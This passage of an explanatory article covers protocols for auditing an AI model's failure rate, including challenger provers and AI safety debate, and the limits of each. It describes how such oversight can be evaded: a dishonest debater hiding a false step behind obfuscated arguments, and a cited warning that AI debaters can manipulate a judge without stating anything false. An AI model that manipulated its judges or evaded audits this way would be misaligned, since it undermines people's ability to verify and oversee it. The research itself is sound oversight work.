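The owner and the auditor may use different judges, such as two teams of human raters. Suppose their verdicts differ on at most one output in 1,000, and the auditor's raters find two bad outputs in 1,000. The owner's raters could then find between one and three, and the auditor can't tell how many. Couteau and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no verdicts, no protocol works if the tolerance is less than twice the rate of disagreement, whatever resources the parties have.

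If the tolerance is larger than that, they give a working protocol. The owner states how many outputs in the sample are bad, and the auditor secretly picks one output. The owner splits its total between the two halves of the sample, then learns which half contains the auditor's pick. It splits that half's total in the same way, and so on until only the picked output remains. The auditor then compares the owner's verdict on that output with its own. If the owner's total is wrong by 5% of the sample, the verdicts differ at least 5% of the time, however the owner splits the total. If the owner is honest, the verdicts differ only as often as the two judges disagree.

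The number of evaluations the auditor needs rises steeply as the judges' rate of disagreement approaches the limit. With a tolerance of 1% and judges who disagree on 0.4% of outputs, the auditor needs about 25 times as many evaluations as with judges who always agree. To distinguish one bad output in a million from two, the judges must disagree on fewer than one output in two million, and it is hard to imagine human raters agreeing that consistently.

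Couteau and colleagues assume that the owner fixes the model before the seeds become known. An owner who can still change the model afterwards could correct its behaviour on those seeds alone. The auditor has to start again after any update to the model, the judge or the input generator.

A result about generated inputs may also be wrong for real users. If the distributions of generated and real inputs are a total variation distance τ apart, their rates of bad outputs can differ by up to τ. A claim that the rate is one in a million therefore carries over to real users only if τ is at most about one in a million, and the protocols can't check this.

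### A challenger who wants to find failures

Proving that a set is large is easier than proving that it is small, so the auditor can invite a second prover, a challenger, to refute the owner. If the owner claims a rate of at most one in a million, the challenger tries to prove that the rate is at least two in a million. The auditor accepts the owner's claim if the challenger fails. With the set lower-bound protocol, the auditor needs at most 177 runs and the challenger needs 129 million.

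Even a challenger with unlimited computing power has at most a 1% chance of refuting a true claim. But a false claim is refuted only if the challenger can find bad seeds and wants to, so it will pass if the challenger lacks the computing time or the owner has paid the challenger to lose.

The challenger's work becomes much easier if the owner has to publish its list of bad seeds, which takes up about 5.5 megabytes. The challenger can then refute the owner by naming one bad seed missing from the list. If the true rate is two in a million, the challenger finds such a seed after at most a million random runs on average, and the auditor confirms it with a single run. But an honest owner must now run the model on all 2⁴⁰ seeds, because a single omission would refute its claim.

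Complexity theorists have long studied refereed games, in which a verifier hears from two opposed provers. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008) reports that such games can decide exactly the problems a computer can solve in exponential time. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version for AI safety, called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

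*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits to check a computation with s elementary steps. One debater writes out the entire computation, and the other points to a single false step. In the audit, the owner would write down the verdict for each of the 2⁴⁰ seeds and add them up. The judge could then verify the exact number of bad seeds by reading fewer than 50 bits and running the model at most twice. However, the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

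### What the challenger has to be able to do

Real debaters have limited computing power, which leads to the problem of obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that the honest debater cannot find the false subclaim, even if both know that it exists. Claims about failure rates are simpler in this respect. If the owner's list omits one seed in a million, a challenger can find an omission in about a million runs, whatever the owner does.

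In the protocol of that 2025 paper, the second debater assigns a probability to each subclaim rather than having to find the flaw, and the first debater has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. An honest second debater then needs only about as much computing power as its opponent. However, the protocol accepts a true claim only if the argument for it is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't affect the conclusion. (An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it.) The claim that failures are rare is very unstable when each subclaim concerns one seed, because reducing the probability that a seed is good from 99.9999% to 99.9998% can make the claim false.

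In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) calculate how much checking such instability requires. In one of their examples, Alice argues that a claim is true because most published papers support it. If she says that two-thirds of the papers do, but most do not, at least a quarter of the papers she cites do not support the claim. Her opponent, Bob, can catch her by checking a few at random. If she cites 50 of 99 papers, one false citation can change the result, and Bob may have to check all 50. The measure they use, fractional block sensitivity, is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second.

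For the owner's claim of one bad seed in a million, the measure is about a million. To raise the rate to two in a million, one good seed in a million has to turn bad, so a random check of the seeds that the owner calls good finds a false verdict with probability about one in a million. Li and colleagues prove that the judge and an honest challenger together need a number of queries proportional to this measure. For the audit, their bound is about 333,000 runs for errors of 1/3, the same as for an auditor facing a single prover. A challenger can therefore do the auditor's work, but cannot avoid it without some other source of information about the model.

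The bound applies to debates in which the judge and the challenger can only query the model. A challenger that can inspect the weights may find failures faster, for example by importance sampling. Under-coverage matters less to a challenger, because it needs only one unlisted bad seed. It must still find a seed that produces the bad output. This is easy if the seed directly supplies the random number for each token, but usually hard if a program expands a short seed into all the random numbers. It may also be possible to estimate rates from the weights without running the network on many inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for simple networks, but the method has good guarantees only for untrained networks.

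Debate assumes that the two AI systems have equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that these assumptions are realistic. They instead use a single prover and consider computations whose result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the answers to their queries are wrong. The verifier then needs about 1/ε queries. When the claim is one bad output in a million, wrong verdicts on more than about one seed in a million could change the result, so the verifier again needs about a million queries.

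In the audit, an automatic judge settles every dispute. Debates about less clear-cut questions also depend on how well a person or a weaker model judges the arguments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that AI systems can manipulate a judge's beliefs without making any directly false claim, so a correct verdict does not make the whole interaction safe. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports mixed results for AI judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.
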